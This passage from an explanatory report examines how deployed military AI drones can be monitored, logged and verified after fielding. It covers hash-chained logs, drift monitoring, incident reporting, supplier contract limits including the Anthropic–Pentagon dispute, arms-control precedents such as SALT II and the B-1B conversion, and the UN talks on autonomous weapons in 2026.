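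Engineers can make a log hard to edit by chaining its entries. Let *r*ₙ be the *n*th entry and *H* the hash function. Each entry then gets the fingerprint

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

which depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it. Anyone who deletes the tenth entry changes every later fingerprint. An investigator who has kept a copy of the last one elsewhere can therefore detect the deletion.

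The log would show a change of role that went through the data link, because an artillery unit's address would appear among the recipients. An analyst could also compare the images from before and after the barn and find that the tracker had switched to a different truck. But the log would not show coordinates that an operator read out over a voice radio, or what the artillery commander did with them. The artillery unit would therefore need its own log with the source of each set of coordinates.

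Somebody also has to read the logs. If 500 drones each flew 200 sorties a year, they would produce 100,000 logs, and reading them at an hour each would occupy more than 50 full-time analysts. If the analysts instead checked a random sample of 300, they would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one example of a fault that occurs on 1% of sorties. For a fault that occurs on one sortie in 10,000, the chance would be only 3%. Software could flag suspicious sorties, such as those in which the tracker's mark moved abruptly, but it would find only the kinds of trouble that somebody had thought of.

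### Evidence against the safety case

Under British guidance, operators should look for signs that an AI system is less safe than its safety case claims. This requires turning the claims into numbers they can compare with experience. Suppose the drone's safety case assumes that the tracker picks up the wrong object once in every 1,000 times the object it is following passes out of sight. After 4,000 disappearances, analysts would expect four mistakes. If they find ten, the assumption is probably wrong, because ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The air force could then restrict the drone to open country until engineers found the cause.

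Nobody labels every image in service with the right answer, so engineers also look for data drift, a change in a model's inputs or outputs from those in training. ("Drift" has a narrower meaning here than in "drift toward lethality".) *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study of civil aviation, includes such monitoring in the evidence that should keep a safety case valid throughout a system's life. It also finds that practical guidance for the operating phase is still vague or relies on processes led by developers and operators.

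On the reconnaissance drone, a data-drift monitor could react to the first snowfall within minutes, before anyone had recorded an error. It might miss a new type of civilian truck that looked much like the military ones in the training data. It would not react if an artillery unit started using the positions the drone reports, because the roads would look the same.

### Incidents and frequent updates

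One squadron may dismiss a wrong track as a one-off, but the same error in ten squadrons suggests a fault. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would establish a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Data on near misses would be especially useful for armed drones because it could reveal a pattern before anyone died. If operators reject nine out of ten wrong attack proposals, there are nine near misses for every wrong attack.

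Such a repository depends on people noticing incidents and being willing to report them. Operators may not realise that they approved a wrong target, or may fear for their careers if they report it. The repository would also miss drift that everyone involved regards as a success. An artillery unit that hits its targets using the reconnaissance drone's tracks would be unlikely to report this as a failure, so the repository's rules would have to list use outside the approved role as an incident even when nothing goes wrong.

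Frequent updates make all this evidence harder to collect. If engineers replace the tracker every two weeks, the fleet flies each version on only about 3,800 sorties. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sorties then has roughly a one-in-three chance of appearing before that version is replaced. If it does appear, the next version may share it, because both were probably trained on most of the same data. The programme should therefore not close the case just because the faulty version is no longer in use. The air force should keep every version it has flown, so that investigators can replay the incident through both the old tracker and the new one.

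A common precaution is to install each update on a few aircraft first. A two-week trial with 20 drones would yield about 150 sorties. By the rule of three, 150 sorties without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 2%. The trial would be enough to catch a badly broken update but not a rare misidentification. Updating less often would produce more evidence about each version but would leave known faults in service for longer.

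According to Harper, the Pentagon's new instruction promotes AI as a way to deliver software faster, but also requires continuous monitoring of performance benchmarks while AI-enabled capabilities are in operation. In its June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House ordered standard methods for testing AI by early October, including methods for verifying conformity and sustaining high-security systems. These could reduce the work of checking each version, although the memorandum allows some methods to stay unpublished.

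### Limits set by a supplier

A supplier might object to a use that the air force tolerates, and could write limits into its contract. The Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's AI for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had set limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute became a public confrontation in February 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen recounts that when the company refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. A legal battle followed.

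Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that today's leading models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that the necessary safeguards do not yet exist. The company did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. A supplier has usually tested its model more than anyone else, so its doubts about reliability deserve attention, but it knows much less about the missions a commander might need the model for.

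Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a company dictating the terms of military decisions. This position has a practical argument as well as a democratic one, since a commander can't safely plan a mission around software whose maker might withdraw it halfway through.

The White House's NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on. It also requires that nobody outside the government be able to materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated reason is to protect "American warfighters".

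As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads may allow exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

Part of the vendor clause would help prevent drift in the reconnaissance drone. If the tracker's maker could send updates whenever it liked, the drone might fly with a network that no authority had examined. A remote off switch would also be dangerous, because an enemy who gained access to it could ground the fleet or blind a drone during a search for a downed pilot. But the clause also removes a possible sanction against misuse. Suppose the maker's licence forbids using the tracker to aim weapons, and a newspaper reveals that artillery units are doing so. The maker could protest, sue or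 refuse to renew the contract, but it could not stop the tracker from working.

Nguyen sees the dispute as being about who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. The vendor clause gives control to the government. He finds it unresolved whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the legal limits, and argues that Congress should have it.

Whoever was right, the episode suggests that a contract is a weak limit on the use of force. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a customer who dislikes the terms can look for another supplier. The supplier also has to discover a breach before it can object, which may be impossible if the model runs on a classified network. A clause that allows all lawful uses adds no restrictions beyond the law, so it would not keep a model out of an autonomous weapon that senior officials had approved.

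A supplier has more influence over what it initially delivers. If the tracker's maker never builds a function that picks out vehicles by itself, an air force that wants one has to add it, and the air force's configuration records should show the change. The vendor clause covers interference with systems that US forces depend on, and does not itself oblige a company to build a particular function. The limit would end once the air force found someone else to build the function.

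### Limits that other states could see

Foreign governments can't normally read an air force's configuration records, so arms-control treaties have relied on differences that outsiders can see. The same airframe can serve as a bomber or a tanker, which poses a problem much like that of dual-use software. SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear forces, used "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a bomber's mission. Each side had to be able to verify these features by its own means, such as satellites.

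SALT II required the Soviet Union to give 31 Myasishchev aircraft, which it used as tankers, differences that showed they could not do a heavy bomber's job. The differences had to be related to function. Red paint on the wings would make a tanker easy to recognise but wouldn't stop it from dropping bombs. If the tanker has no bomb bay, somebody has to rebuild it before it can serve as an ordinary bomber.

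The US Senate never approved SALT II, but the United States and the Soviet Union both pledged to respect its limits, and the United States did so until 1986. It also fitted curved fairings to the wing roots of B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could distinguish them from other B-52Gs. The fairings identified the bombers but, unlike the removal of a bomb bay, did not affect what they could carry.

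The conversion of the B-1B bomber relied on removing a capability. The United States gave up the aircraft's nuclear role in 1994, but the bomber still counted as nuclear under the START arms-control treaty. According to the US Air Force's fact sheet on the bomber, the service made two physical changes between 2007 and 2011. Technicians first welded a metal sleeve into the rear attachment point of each set of pylon fittings, so crews could no longer mount the pylons for nuclear cruise missiles. They then removed two cable connectors from each weapons bay. Only nuclear weapons used these connectors, and without them the pre-arm signal could not reach a weapon.

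Russian inspectors visited the bombers' bases to check the changes. They could look at a welded sleeve and a missing connector without learning much about the rest of the bomber, which could still carry conventional weapons. The Air Force could have reversed the changes, but only by working on each aircraft and risking discovery at the next inspection.

Even physical conversions caused disputes. In February 2018 Russia's Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that 41 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine missile launchers converted by the United States were incapable of nuclear use. Inspections under New START, the successor treaty, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026, which ended Russia's right to examine the B-1Bs.

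Similar changes to the reconnaissance drone could reassure other states that it would not acquire missiles as the Predator did. But they would not stop it from sending positions to an artillery unit, because it uses the same radio to send them to a rescue helicopter.

### Why software has no visible mark

An armed drone would look the same in a satellite photograph before and after a software update that lets it select targets without a communications link. An air force could also load the approved software for an inspection and replace it an hour after the inspectors left.

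Inspectors who could read the software might also discover how to jam or deceive the drone, so few states would let them read it. On the last day of the September 2026 talks in Geneva, Turkey insisted that nobody should read the final report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. Access might not be enough anyway, because inspectors can't tell from a network's parameters which trucks it will mistake for rocket launchers.

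A state could declare a digital fingerprint of its approved software, and inspectors could check that the software on every drone at a base matched it, without seeing the code. They would still have to trust the chip that calculated each drone's fingerprint. A match also would not show that the software respects any limit, because a state could declare the fingerprint of software that attacks without an operator.

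### Sealed records of attacks

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the attacks themselves, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They were considering how to verify a treaty that banned autonomous weapons and required human control of each attack. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the system records the time, the sensor images, the operator's identity and the command.
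2. A computer calculates the record's fingerprint, which seals it, since any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The state keeps the record secret, while the fingerprint is available to an international body.
4. If that body later questions an attack, the state shows it the record, and the body checks the record against the fingerprint.

The body learns nothing about an attack from its fingerprint alone, so the method is much less intrusive than reading source code. The fingerprints also need very little storage, at 320 kilobytes for 10,000 attacks.

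For the armed drone, this check would catch a state that invented an operator's order after an attack had gone wrong. It would miss an order that a program had forged before the record was sealed. It would also miss an attack that produced no record, unless someone on the ground reported the strike and the body found it had no matching record fingerprint. A genuine record could prove that an operator pressed the button, but not that the operator looked at the image first. The unarmed drone would produce no attack records, so its part in an artillery strike would appear only if artillery units had to record where their coordinates came from.

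A state at war is also unlikely to release records that show what its sensors can see. It might agree to release them some years later, which would delay the check, or let a few trusted inspectors view them on its own premises, which would make the check less independent.

Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers mechanisms for arms inspections and continuous verification. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of CNAS suggest that states could regulate physical characteristics or observable behaviour instead of software. For example, two neighbours might agree to keep armed drones at least 50 kilometres from their border. Both could check compliance by radar. The rule would reduce the harm hidden software could do, but it would not reveal whether a person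 had chosen the targets.

The plan by Blycha and colleagues includes a register of AI systems, which could hold the fingerprints of approved models. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust a register run by the drone's owner, so the register would help states verify each other's AI systems only if they shared control of it.

### The UN talks after November 2026

International talks have mainly treated changes to weapons as a matter for each state. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, states should review modifications with "a significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

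The second provision would rule out an adaptive drone that widened its own search area. The first would require a review if engineers trained an autonomous weapon to attack supply trucks as well as radar trucks. It is less clear whether routine retraining would have a significant impact. Neither provision would cover the reconnaissance drone unless states treated it and an armed partner as one weapon system.

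The chair later tried to make such thresholds clearer. On 3 September 2026 he told delegates that the revised text used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). However, "material" still doesn't set a numerical limit. NSPM-11 and the House defence bill also use the word for changes to AI systems, and neither sets a threshold that engineers could test.

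In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep the July draft's requirements for traceability and for tests in realistic and variable environments, in addition to reviews. It also wanted to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. This would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, which may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon reaches it. The restriction would therefore guard against changes in the target, which no check on the weapon's software can detect.

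Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the report the expert group adopted in September was significantly watered down, but notes that a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules. Russia was not among them. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions because existing law already applies to these weapons. He wanted each state to decide on its own methods of human control.

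A review conference in November then had to decide how to act on the report. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions needed consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still open. The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

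Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the UN talks. Those states could then agree on inspections or sealed records without a Russian veto, but if Russia and the United States stayed out of the treaty, nobody would gain the right to check their aircraft. The December 2025 draft from the UN talks provided only for a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews. Adding a right to check another state's updates would need the consent of Russia, which wants to choose its own methods of control, and of Turkey, which rejects any duty to share source code.
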